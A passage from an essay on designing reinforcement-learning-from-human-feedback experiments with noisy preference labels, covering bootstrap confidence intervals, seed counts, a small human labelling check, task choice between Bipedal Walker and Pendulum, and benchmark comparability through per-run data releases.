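3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate confidence interval, and the tasks differ clearly if it excludes zero.

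If runs vary by about a fifth of the gap between J(0) and J(trivial), and the losses are around 30%, the interval with eight runs extends roughly 25 percentage points either side of the estimate. With three runs it would extend about 40. Eight runs would therefore probably confirm a difference between losses of 10% and 50%, but not one between 20% and 35%. Experimenters should calculate this interval before they start, to see which claims their budget can support.

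The human check can be small. In Shin and colleagues' pilot study, six volunteers answered 100 queries each. Here, five people could all judge the same 100 pairs of walking clips, which would take each person less than ten minutes at Christiano and colleagues' rate of three to five seconds a pair. The experimenter sorts the pairs into thirds by the gap in true reward and counts how often people prefer the clip with the lower reward in each third. If people made errors at a fixed rate, the expected share would be the same in every third. If they mostly err on close pairs, the experimenter can build a simulated teacher that does the same and rerun one condition with it.

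With about 33 pairs in each third, the check can detect only large differences, and it doesn't measure how well an agent would learn from these five people. It also raises concerns such as consent, which Páez Franco avoided by using synthetic data, so a student should ask about ethics approval early.

Suppose the performance loss is clearly larger in Bipedal Walker, and only Pendulum has more labels than it needs. The results would then support the conclusion that random reversals harm PPO agents more in Bipedal Walker than in Pendulum at 500 comparisons, and that Pendulum's extra labels are a likely reason. They would not show that errors do more harm in harder tasks generally, because the study has only two tasks and they differ in many other ways.

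### Cost and comparability

Few students or small laboratories may have the resources to do all this, but the most valuable part, training on a trivial reward, also requires the least. It needs no labels or reward model, and a handful of runs can reveal that a task is useless for the purpose. An experimenter who still has too little time should narrow the claim before cutting the number of seeds. Eight runs per condition on one task with one flip rate can support a modest conclusion, but three runs in each of 36 conditions may not support any.

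A more serious objection is that results become impossible to compare if everyone picks different environments. Shared benchmarks help with this, and they also make it harder for researchers to pick tasks that make a new method look good. But existing results are less comparable than they look. Two papers can both report returns on "CartPole" but use versions with different rewards, or both report results at "30% errors" when one used four times as many labels as the other.

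The best compromise is probably to keep one standard environment with its usual settings and add others chosen to test the property in the claim. Bean and colleagues similarly advise people who modify a benchmark to report results on the original as well. Publishing the return of every run would also help. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmarks' validity problems get worse when researchers release only totals, not the result for each test item. For a feedback experiment, the equivalent is a small file with every run's return, including the trivial-reward runs, along with the environment version and the number of labels. Other researchers could then calculate whichever measure of loss they need for a comparison without retraining anything.
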